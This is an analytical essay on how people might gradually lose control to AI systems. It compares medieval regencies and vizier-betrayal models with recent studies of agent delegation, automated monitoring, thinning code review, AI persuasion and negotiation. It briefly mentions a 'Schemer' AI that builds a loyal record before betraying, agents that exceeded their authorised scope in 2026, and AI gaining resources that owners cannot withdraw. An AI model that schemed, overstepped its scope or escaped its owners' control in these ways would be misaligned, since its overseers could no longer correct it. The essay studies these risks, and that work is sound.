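Henry VI's councillors had plenty of opportunity to keep power. The king was a child who could not object, and the kingdom had just acquired a claim to the French throne that was worth a great deal to whoever managed it. His uncle Humphrey, Duke of Gloucester, asked to govern as regent, citing Henry V's will, but the lords refused. In December 1422 they made him Protector instead, with limited powers, and only while his elder brother, the Duke of Bedford, was away in France. Another nobleman had charge of the child. The council made the main appointments collectively, and its rules required the clerk to record which lords were present for each decision.

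Gloucester kept asking for more power, and the other lords kept refusing. In 1425 his quarrel with Henry Beaufort, the bishop of Winchester, brought their armed followers face to face at London Bridge, and Bedford had to come back from France to settle it. The councillors had their own interests, but each had more to fear from a rival gaining control of the king than from the king growing up, and all of them could understand what the others were doing.

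The councillors also knew when the arrangement would end. In 1434, when Henry was twelve and had begun trying to govern, they told him he did not yet know enough. In November 1437, shortly before he turned sixteen, they accepted that he had come of age. From then on, a councillor who had taken royal land would have had to explain it to a king who could take it back.

A similar arrangement failed in 1483. Richard, Duke of Gloucester, became Protector for his twelve-year-old nephew Edward V and made himself king within two months. Richard had custody of the boy from the start, had leading rivals killed and sent for troops from the north. Edward was much more capable than a baby, so a wider capability gap between king and protector can't explain why he lost his throne while the infant Henry VI kept his.

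Henry governed disastrously as an adult. He gave away land and offices so freely that in the early 1440s a clerk of the council recorded that a single grant had cost the king 1,000 marks. The Duke of Suffolk came to dominate the court, the English lost Normandy by 1450, and the crown's debts rose far beyond its income. In 1453 Henry suffered a mental collapse that lasted more than a year. The Duke of York became Protector, gave up the post when the king recovered, and took up arms a few months later. York's son deposed Henry in 1461.

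Historians disagree about whether Henry made the bad decisions himself or signed whatever Suffolk and others put in front of him. If he made them, he lost his kingdom by using his control badly, not by losing control to a delegate. If he only signed them, he was a figurehead of the kind Grace and Young have in mind, but he became one after his minority. While he was a child, everyone agreed that he couldn't decide, so nobody could get a grant just by getting his approval. Once he was legally competent, though not actually so, his signature was valid and anyone who reached him with a document could use it, which left him less safe than he had been as a child.

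### Why a competent vizier is dangerous

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model the choice that faced men like Suffolk and Pepin. In their model, a dictator needs a minister, or vizier, and an enemy may offer the vizier a reward for betraying the dictator. If the plot fails, the dictator punishes the vizier, probably with death. A more competent vizier is better at telling which enemies can win. This helps the dictator while the vizier is loyal, but it also helps the vizier judge when he would gain by changing sides.

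As an invented example, suppose one plotter in five is strong enough to win with the vizier's help. Keeping his job is worth 1 to the vizier, a successful betrayal is worth 3, and a failed one is worth 0. A vizier who can't tell strong plotters from weak ones expects 0.6 from joining any of them, so he stays loyal. One who judges them correctly 80 per cent of the time expects 1.5 from joining those he thinks are strong, so he joins them, and the dictator falls in 16 plots out of 100. Below 67 per cent accuracy, a vizier stays loyal even when he thinks the plotter is strong.

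Egorov and Sonin expect vulnerable dictators to choose mediocre but loyal viziers. If three plotters in ten are strong enough to win, a vizier stays loyal only until his accuracy reaches 54 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. Better pay helps up to a point. If the job is worth 2 instead of 1, and one plotter in five is strong, the vizier stays loyal until his accuracy reaches 89 per cent. But a dictator can break his promises, and he can punish a traitor only if he survives.

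Past loyalty can also be misleading. By these numbers, a vizier with perfect judgement would refuse four plotters out of five. After several years of refusals he would look completely reliable, but he would still betray the dictator at the first good opportunity. The kind of AI system that Cotra calls a Schemer could build up the same record.

*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), written by one of the model's creators, calls it a "toy model" and warns that such models give a rough idea of how things work but are often no use for precise forecasts. The model's vizier can help an enemy win but can't take the throne himself, as Pepin did. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues have been working on a model in which the agent can try to become the principal through a palace or military coup.

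Henry VI's councillors fit the model fairly well. None of them could be sure of winning if he tried to seize the king, because the others were about as strong and shrewd as he was. Richard had better reason to expect to win in 1483.

### Whether a king's ability mattered

Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, found that a king's own ability made a large difference to his country. It should have made little difference if competent advisers usually ruled on behalf of incapable kings. The study covered 339 reigns in thirteen European states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries, using ratings by Frederick Adams Woods, a biology lecturer who graded monarchs' intellects in the early twentieth century. Woods rated 128 of the rulers as clearly incapable, 123 as clearly capable and 88 as neither.

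Ratings like these are suspect, because historians may call a king clever when his country did well. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore used inbreeding to predict rulers' ability. European royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing that this harmed their children, and how closely a king's parents were related could not depend on what happened during his reign. Among the 238 rulers with good enough family trees, more inbred kings were markedly less able. Using only the differences in ability that inbreeding predicts, Ottinger and Voigtländer estimated that raising a ruler's ability by one standard deviation expanded the state's territory by 16 per cent over a reign and its urban population by 14 per cent. One standard deviation is slightly less than the gap between a middling king and a clearly capable one.

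The ratings warrant caution. When a research assistant independently graded 171 of the same rulers, the grade matched Woods's in 98 cases and was the opposite in 20. But Woods believed that royal intermarriage produced better rulers, so his bias should have hidden the result rather than created it. Territory and city populations also don't depend on anyone's opinion of the ruler.

The study measures how states performed, so it can't show directly who made the decisions. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with a Europe in which able ministers routinely took over from incapable kings and governed well. Either incapable kings kept enough real authority to do damage, or the people who ruled through them did the damage. Carlos II of Spain, the most inbred ruler in the data, suggests how ruling through a king could go wrong. He became king at four, and the historian whom Ottinger and Voigtländer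 quote judged him incapable of governing, of choosing ministers and even of keeping them in power. He still remained king until he died in 1700. A minister who depends on such a king's favour can lose it to the next person who gets the king's attention.

For rulers without substantial limits from parliaments or other bodies, one standard deviation more ability increased territory by about 14 per cent. For rulers who faced such limits, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This comparison is much less reliable than the main result, because only about one reign in twenty counts as constrained and inbreeding predicts ability poorly within that group. Even if the difference is real, the limits protected the state and its subjects from an incapable king by reducing his power, so they did not help him keep control.

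### From regents to AI systems

Rulers rarely lost power permanently through incapacity alone. Henry VI's councillors governed for fifteen years because he became king as an infant, and Carlos II was disabled all his life, but neither case led to a takeover by a minister. The permanent losses happened when a rival had land, money and soldiers that did not depend on the ruler's favour. Shah Alam II lost to such a rival even though he was not incapable. The Fujiwara regents are the main exception, but they needed to control whom an emperor met and married rather than be cleverer than he was.

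AI systems do not start with estates or armies. If the historical pattern holds, owners could fairly easily reverse their delegation to AI systems until the systems, or the people behind them, had resources that the owners could no longer withdraw. It therefore matters whether a delegate can build up such resources out of the owner's own, as the mayors of the palace probably did.

The famous cases also make regents look worse than they were, because people remember the ministers who took the throne rather than those who gave up power. Regency was a normal part of hereditary monarchy. Ottinger and Voigtländer's *Supplement to History's Masters* classes 65 of the 339 reigns, about a fifth, as rule by regents. Hugh Capet's family held the French throne from 987 until the Revolution, even though Louis XIV became king at four and Louis XV at five. Louis XV's regent was next in line if the boy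 died, but he still handed over power. Some handovers led to fighting. Alfonso V of Portugal became king at six, in 1438, and when he took over from his uncle Peter eleven years later, Peter died in battle against the king's army. Nobody seems to have counted how many regents tried to keep power and how many succeeded, so there is no reliable rate to apply to AI systems.

Even a good estimate of how often figurehead rulers regained power would be based on children who grew up. Edward III had to survive Mortimer for less than four years, and by the time he arrested him, he was just as capable. His supporters could expect rewards from him for decades. People who hand decisions to AI systems may find the capability gap wider each year, and nobody advising them would have to prepare for them catching up.

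Regents were also human, so they grew old, could be in only one place at a time, and had rivals who understood politics as well as they did. One of Kangxi's four regents died of natural causes before the crisis, and Edward needed to seize only one man in one castle. An AI system that runs in many data centres could not be seized in one place. Its rivals might include other AI systems able to judge its work. These could act as a check, as the other lords did in 1422, but only if they did not share its aims or flaws.

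In one respect, people are much better placed than a child king. An infant king has never governed and has no supporters who personally owe him their positions, whereas humanity starts with billions of adults and already runs its own governments, courts and armies. People would have to give up a great deal of power before they depended on AI advisers as much as the infant Henry VI depended on his.

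## Which decisions AI systems make now

People already own software that far outperforms them at many tasks, yet they haven't become figureheads. A chess program can beat any grandmaster, but its owner still decides whether to play chess. AI Impacts offers this as a counterargument to its own case.

The counterargument works because most software chooses how to reach a goal that somebody has set. The heir with the $10 million fund might tell a trading program to keep 60 per cent of the money in shares. The program could make thousands of trades a year, and she could still check in a minute whether it had met the target. She has control because the program follows her goals when they change. If she lowered the target to 40 per cent, it would sell shares.

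Suppose she instead tells an AI system to manage the fund sensibly. The system has to decide how much risk she should take, whether she should own tobacco companies, and whether a steady income matters more to her than growth. These are choices among aims, and she might not notice that she has handed them over, because she gave an instruction and the system followed it.

So a large capability gap and many delegated decisions aren't enough to make people lose control. But the success of ordinary software is much weaker evidence about systems that also fill in aims that people leave unstated. It is also mainly evidence that the software's owners keep control, and they may not be the people it affects. A company can firmly control its recommender system while its users have little control over what they see. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, lists manipulation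 through recommender systems and targeted advertising among the risks to users.

### Choosing means and choosing aims

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions, such as visiting websites or editing files, to complete a task. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) places 30 of them on a scale from L1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to L5, where the agent has full autonomy and the user only observes. Browser agents operate at L4 or L5. Users of five of the agents can't easily step in between sending a request and getting the result. Six agents can run without human involvement after an event such as a new email triggers them. Twenty have a documented way to pause or stop them.

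However, *Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The two sources disagree mostly because they define autonomy differently. L5 in the index describes how an agent works once it has a task, whereas full autonomy in *Defining AI Agents* means performing all tasks without oversight or control. An agent that books a flight without interruption could be at L5 even though the traveller chose the destination.

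Companies often delegate whole tasks. In September 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* reported that 77 per cent of companies' use of the AI model Claude followed automation patterns, often including "full task delegation". The figure comes from use through the interface that connects Claude to companies' own software. It probably overstates delegation in general, because people who want to discuss their work with Claude can use the chat app instead.

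### AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies are a good place to look for decisions passing to AI systems, because they have early access to the best models and strong reasons to use them. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development its model Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

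Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" here means that Claude worked at AL4, doing most of a task that somebody else had chosen. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of leading a project, which usually includes some say in what the project is for. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, where a system would also have to identify the problem and decide what work was needed.

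The measurement is rough. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. If the models overrated Claude's role equally in both months, the 26 per cent would be too high, but most of the rise since February would still be real.

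Supervision at this scale is largely automated. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an online monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. In a separate company-wide check, software flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which selected about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, for a person to read. Researchers also supervise their own agents, so people see more than these 50.

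OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The figure doesn't show whether an intervention rescued a failing task or only sped it up.

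This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 26 per cent. The companies measured different things, and a person can supervise an AL4 task by intervening in it.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction, and the company says that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. But the amount of output is a poor guide to influence. An agent might write 10,000 lines of code that change nothing important, then answer in a few words when a researcher asks which of two experiments to run next. If researchers usually take such advice, agents could have some real authority over the direction of research while producing almost no planning text.

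OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Such a system would choose some of its own aims, at least within the company's overall priorities.

### Whether people still review the work

People who let an AI system decide how to pursue their aims need some way to notice when its choices don't serve those aims. Programmers use code review, in which colleagues can examine a proposed change before merging it into the program. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, and human review has become the bottleneck there.

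*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied code review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 at the end of the study period.

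Not all of this increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they adopted AI tools with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46. The tools weren't randomly assigned, so they are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase.

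Review changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests also grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 at the end of the period. The number with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, even though their share fell. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

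Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that developers merged dropped only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality because, as He and colleagues put it, "the gate itself has changed" once review becomes lenient or automated. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after approval. If reviewers had started approving a lot of obviously broken code, developers should have had to undo more of it.

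But somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, so reverts can miss an undiscovered security hole, or code that works today but will be hard to change in three years. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they don't rule out problems that develop more slowly. The study also can't show whether the developers still understood their own software.

Reviewers probably read less because they were short of time, rather than because they had learned to trust AI-written code. The number of reviewers grew only by half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, AI-written ones were no less likely to get human review and drew about 9 per cent more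 human comments.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the median gap between these and pull requests with traces was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how colleagues treat AI-written code. For contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the share of work reviewed fell below 30 per cent, or to 40 per cent in repositories active throughout. But even in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, colleagues had reviewed only about half of these contributors' work.

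In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. In contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments on average than those from humans. Comment counts may overstate human review, however, because bots wrote about half of the review comments at the company that He et al. studied.

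### Personal decisions

Software engineers mostly ask AI systems how to achieve aims they already have, whereas people who ask a chatbot whether to leave their husband are asking for something closer to an aim. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases of the second kind in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic at the time.

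Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't really hers, or acts against her own values. So someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS loses a skill but no power, which agrees with the counterargument about ordinary software. Deferring to an expert isn't disempowering in itself either.

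People's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Delegated action, for example, was severe if a user handed over many decisions across different parts of life. More than 95 per cent of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

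Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. Severe delegation of moral judgements and severe delegation of actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

The rates varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. Some users asked the chatbot to write their romantic messages in full and appeared to send them unchanged. A few later told it they regretted this, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations,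 and signs that they had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent. These figures are probably underestimates, since most people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot.

Claude's users were more likely to defer to it about their marriages than about programming, although it is probably much better at programming than at judging a stranger's marriage from one side of the story. Disempowerment potential was also more common among users who were in distress or had become dependent on the chatbot. These findings fit poorly with the premise that decisions go to whoever makes them best. People sometimes give up a decision because they are lonely or frightened, whether or not the system is good at making it.

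To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues assessed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those topics. New models, changes in who leaves ratings, or a growing willingness to confide in a chatbot may have contributed. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, so this is weak evidence about everyone else.

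Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. They did so less often than average when they appeared to have acted against their own values. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect advice that users come to regret, but not false beliefs that users never discover. Developers also use models to score answers during training. In a test of one such model on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often answers were disempowering.

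### Decisions nobody assigned

Some AI agents, including agents at OpenAI, exceeded their authorised scope in 2026. This gives some support to AI Impacts' extra premise, that AI systems will often be able to make decisions nobody gave them. But the premise is about systems that gain the power to make decisions by manipulating situations, and people would lose control only if they also couldn't take that power back. OpenAI could still pause training on its latest models and restrict its research more tightly.

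### What makes people hand over a decision, or keep it

Companies are delegating work to AI even when it is expensive. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The companies are paying for speed and extra output. If prices fell, it would also make sense to delegate many decisions that aren't worth the current price.

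Keeping a person involved also slows the work, and an agent that stops every two minutes for permission saves little time. *Agent-Native Applications* (November 2026) warns that frequent or rushed approval requests can also make the review worse. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners based permission decisions on the task, its scope and its risk. How closely they then watched the agent depended partly on trust, how much time they had and how tired they were. They also cared about whether they could undo an action, which is a sensible reason to let an agent rename a file but not delete a database.

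People also delegate more as they get used to a system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that experienced users of its coding tool increasingly let it run without approving anything by hand. They may have learned when it is reliable, or just grown tired of approving its actions. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, said it wasn't clear whether automation had grown because models became more capable or because people became more comfortable with them (Claims Journal, 2025).

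Competition can force workers to delegate decisions to AI systems. He et al. note that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. An engineer there might have to delegate decisions even if she believes she makes better ones alone. Sharma et al. expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If such teams win because they are faster, and their human members leave the value judgements to the AI system, important work could drift away from human values even though a person is still nominally responsible for it.

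Liability, however, gives a bank a reason to keep a loan officer in charge of approving loans. But her approval may become a formality. If she approves 300 AI recommendations a day without reading them, she still takes the blame, but the AI system is in effect making the decisions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that pro forma approval leaves an agent with more autonomy than the official policy states. It suggests checking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. A bank could also insert incorrect proposals into the queue, block them from taking effect, and count how many the loan officer catches.

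## Worse bargains and persuasion

People who make every decision themselves can still lose resources to a more capable party, because they can agree to bad terms. Suppose a seller values an item at $10 and a buyer values it at $30. Both gain at any price in between. At $18, the buyer gains $12 and the seller gains $8. If the seller bargains better and gets $24, the buyer gains only $6 and the seller gains $14.

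The buyer is still better off than if she had refused to trade. But if she and the seller each started with $100, her share of their combined wealth falls from 50 per cent to about 48 per cent, whereas at a price of $18 it would have risen to about 51 per cent. Poor bargaining alone therefore causes her a relative loss. The trade can't cause her an absolute loss as long as she knows what the item is worth to her and is free to walk away.

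If the item is worth only $20 to her and she misjudges it, paying $24 leaves her $4 worse off. She might make this mistake on her own, or the seller might deceive her. He could also pressure her, for example by threatening to cut off a service she depends on unless she buys. Misjudging the item reduces her control as well as her wealth, because she spends money on something that doesn't serve her goals, whereas a buyer who only gets a poor price still gets something she wants.

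### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents spent a week in December 2025 trading the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

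Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, represented every participant. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

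The stronger model got better prices as both seller and buyer. Comparing sales of the same items, Anthropic estimated that Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and that Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference was about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it in one market and $38 when Haiku sold it in another.

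Anthropic also reports that the average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that a Haiku buyer overpaid for the same item, so most of it probably arose because the Opus-Haiku and Opus-Opus pairs traded different items.

The people with weaker agents gave little sign of noticing that their deals were worse. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides and either end meant very unfair to one side, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic takes this to mean that people on the losing end might not realise they are worse off. But a buyer who pays $24 for something worth $30 to her has good reason to call the deal fair, especially if she doesn't know that the seller would have accepted much less.

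Participants also ranked their results from the four markets, without knowing which models had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus market higher. Chance could easily produce such a split (p = 0.345), but a sample this small would miss a moderate preference. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to rank the Opus market higher to pass the usual 5 per cent test. The rankings therefore don't show whether nobody noticed the difference or a clear majority did.

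The market was also a friendly one, among colleagues at an AI company who had volunteered to trade cheap items. One asked his agent not to haggle because he wanted to be thought of as nice. Prices exist only for completed deals, so part of Opus's apparent advantage may come from finding better opportunities. The experiment also compared owners whose agents differed in capability, and the results may differ when a person bargains alone against an AI system.

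One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, because it had too little information about him. A weaker model can't have been the reason, since this happened in the real market, where every agent was Opus. Even at a very good price, a second snowboard would have been of little use to him.

### Negotiations between unequal agents

An earlier study found similar price effects with older models. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents bargain over electronics, vehicles and houses. Compared with deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, a weaker model paid 1 to 2 per cent more when it replaced the buyer and received 7 to 14 per cent less when it replaced the seller.

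These losses are small on single trades but could compound over many. Some of the weaker agents also caused absolute losses. The worst, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its buyer's budget about 12 per cent of the time and sold below cost about 8 per cent of the time. Several models paid more than the list price when they had large budgets, often because they had told the seller their budget.

The most capable model doesn't always get the best terms, however. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over quantity and price. The stronger of two OpenAI models did better as the seller: GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 selling to GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when the roles were reversed. But Alibaba's flagship model kept 27 per cent of the joint gains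 when it sold to the flagships of the other two companies.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found something similar in simulated house sales. GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model, frequently captured the whole surplus as a seller, while GPT-4o-mini did badly even when the scenario favoured it. General capability therefore doesn't reliably predict which model gets the better deal when models come from different families or bargain differently. These experiments can't show whether a much larger capability gap would outweigh these differences.

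An owner can also choose to take a smaller share of the gains, and giving up a few dollars to be fair isn't a loss of control. In a trading game described in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people made concessions because of fairness norms, and language models accepted most offers. Programs that used Bayesian statistics bargained harder and often refused offers.

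In Liang and Xu's experiment, an agent's patience affected the split more than its capability did. They told each agent how much it would lose by delaying. Their experimental factors together explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in the buyer's share, and of that explained variation, these delay settings accounted for 90 per cent and capability for 8 per cent. But in Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once Anthropic allowed for the higher prices those sellers had asked for. Perhaps telling an agent to be tough changes only its manner, whereas an agent that loses little by waiting has a reason to refuse a poor offer. If so, a less capable owner can partly make up for the gap in capability by not needing a deal quickly.

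Capability made a much clearer difference to absolute losses. Liang and Xu instructed every agent to reject contracts that would lose it money. In 19.2 per cent of negotiations between the weakest models, one side accepted such a contract. The rate was 0.6 per cent for middling models and zero for flagships. Nearly all the failures came from two older models that could not reason step by step before answering.

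Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weak agents. The check only compares an offer with the owner's costs or expected revenue, so it requires no bargaining skill. An owner could use it to rule out most absolute losses of this kind, though she would still sometimes get a smaller share of the gains. It wouldn't help a buyer who believes a $20 item is worth $30, because the check would use the wrong value.

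A more capable trader can also benefit the weaker party. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with different kinds of AI help. When some players let an AI delegate trade for them, the gains of players who weren't using it rose by 21.6 per cent. The delegates proposed good trades that people had missed, and they didn't exploit the other players. Liang and Xu found that pairs of flagship models achieved 98.9 per cent of the possible joint gains, compared with 91.0 per cent for pairs of the weakest models. In the worked trade, a buyer could be better off with a tough bargainer who finds the item than with an easy one who never offers it.

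### Persuading people to part with money

A persuasive seller can change what the buyer thinks an item is worth. If he wrongly convinces her that an item worth $20 to her is worth $30, she will willingly pay $24 and lose $4. But if he tells her about a real use for it that she hadn't thought of, it may become worth $30 to her. So evidence that AI systems are persuasive isn't enough to show that they make people poorer.

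AI systems are persuasive in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, without knowing which, and then rated it again. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the policies and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

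The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but the debaters still ended up 4.1 points behind. They matched it only when the researchers limited it to about 50 words per message and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying. Without these limits, it wrote almost 300 words at a time and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, rather than about 12.

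Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI systems won mainly by supplying more information. The information didn't have to be correct, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants also judged accuracy poorly. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims they had read. Misjudgements like this can leave someone with an absolute loss rather than just a smaller gain.

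In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, or chatted about a neutral topic. Compared with the neutral group, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Some of the people who talked to Claude may have been glad to give, so the extra 21 pence isn't necessarily a loss by their own standards. But the result shows that the AI system's advantage in changing opinions extends to spending, at least for very small sums.

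In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among people who answered the policy questions a second time, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither group of fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. One conversation therefore doesn't give an AI system lasting influence over most people. But a persuader seeking a payment needs the effect to last only until the person pays, and could start another conversation the next day.

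The setting favoured AI in some ways. Survey participants were paid, and their conversations in the opinion experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, longer than most people would give an unsolicited message. They were talking to strangers, and a friend or family doctor might be much harder to beat. The researchers also told the AI systems what to argue for, so the results don't show whether a system would use this ability for its own aims.

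A Google DeepMind study came closer to testing a financial adviser with a hidden agenda. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. In the financial part, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. Some then discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly instructed to promote one of the funds, while others read cards that favoured one. Afterwards they could stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy. The two groups differed significantly in their beliefs and in their willingness to stake the money.

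The study found no consistent link between how often the model used manipulative tactics, such as false urgency, and how often it succeeded, so a regulator who looked only for obvious tricks could miss effective manipulation.

### Older people and their savings

Experiments with AI systems have so far involved small sums and short periods. Older people with failing memories show what can happen over years when people become less able to manage the money they own. *The WALLET Study* summarises research on American survey data which found that people with significant memory loss over four years lost on average over $30,000 more wealth than people without it. *Financial Decision Making and Wealth Loss in Older Adults* (Lichtenberg, Flores and Rorai, 2023) examined a year of bank statements from 114 older adults and found that the 67 who reported cognitive impairment were more likely to have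 lost wealth.

Many people with cognitive decline don't notice how much they have declined. In a survey of 663 older people, *Discrepancy in the perception of symptoms of cognitive decline between older adults* found that only 46.3 per cent of those with the lowest scores on a cognitive test had noticed becoming more forgetful. Mazzonna and Peracchi (2024), in *Are Older People Aware of Their Cognitive Decline?*, found that people with a severe decline were more likely to lose wealth if they were unaware of it. The losses were mostly in financial wealth and fell mainly on richer people who had been active in the stock market. They attribute the losses to bad financial decisions rather than a sensible plan to run down investments (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution, 2024). *Time Stamps and Cognitive Decline* reports the same pattern in Europe.

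Awareness doesn't always protect people, though. Flores, Hall and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Subjective Cognitive Decline and Excessive Spending in WALLET study participants*, looked at 83 older adults with early memory loss. Overspending was more common among the 25 who said their memory loss affected their financial decisions than among the 58 who said it didn't. Perhaps the 25 noticed the problem because they had already overspent. The sample is small, and a study at a single point in time can't show whether the awareness or the overspending came first.

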